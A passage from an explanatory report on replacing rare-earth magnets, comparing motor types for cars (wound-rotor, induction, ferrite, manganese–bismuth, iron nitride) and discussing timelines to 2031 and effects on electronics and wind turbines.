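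If Kulik's team found an excellent compound by late 2029, developers would still need several years to raise its coercivity, about three to build a factory and three to five to qualify it in a motor. Some of this work can overlap, but finishing by the mid-2030s would be fast, and 15 to 20 years from discovery seems more likely for most compounds. The same applies to the 25 New Hampshire candidates.

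### What could change by the end of 2031

| Option | Size and mass for the same torque | Efficiency | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium magnet without dysprosium or terbium | about the same, with good cooling | about the same | no heavy rare earths to buy | in production cars |
| Wound-rotor motor | larger | lower in town, good at speed | no magnets, more copper | in production cars |
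| Induction motor | larger | lower, because of rotor heat | no magnets | in production cars |
| Reluctance motor alone | larger | lower | cheap rotor, larger inverter | no mass-produced car |
| Ferrite motor | usually larger | depends on the design | cheap magnets | one motor of a past hybrid, prototypes |
| Manganese–bismuth motor | 60% more volume, 65% more mass | no figure | 32% lower | design study |
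| Iron nitride motor | 10% smaller and lighter in a simulation for Niron | 1 to 2 points higher, according to Niron | competitive at scale, according to Niron | prototypes |

Carmakers could use more wound-rotor and induction motors within five years, because the factories and designs exist. Magnet makers could also use low-dysprosium grades more widely, and the new plants outside China should be producing steadily by then. Recycling of anything other than factory waste will probably add little before the late 2030s. Iron nitride could replace some rare-earth magnets in loudspeakers, pumps and small motors, but hardly any in traction motors, and compounds that have only been predicted will not contribute within the five years.

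Changing the traction motor also solves only part of a carmaker's problem, because all cars have magnets in their speakers, steering and wipers. Rowntree recalls that Ford shut down its Explorer line in May 2025, even though most Explorers run on petrol. The small parts Niron wants to supply first could therefore matter more in the next shortage than its traction motors.

Electronics makers can adopt a new magnet sooner than carmakers. Rowntree puts their design cycle at up to 12 months, and a loudspeaker stays much cooler than a traction motor. But a phone has little room for a larger magnet, and most speakers have no equivalent of the induction motor, which works without permanent magnets.

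Makers of onshore wind turbines can switch to a gearbox and an induction generator, which many already use. They have stronger reasons to keep neodymium offshore, where repairs are expensive. Rowntree expects turbines to be among the last products to use iron nitride. Turbines are better suited to recycling than cars because one offshore turbine yields as much magnet material as about 3,000 cars. However, most turbines standing today will run for another decade or more.
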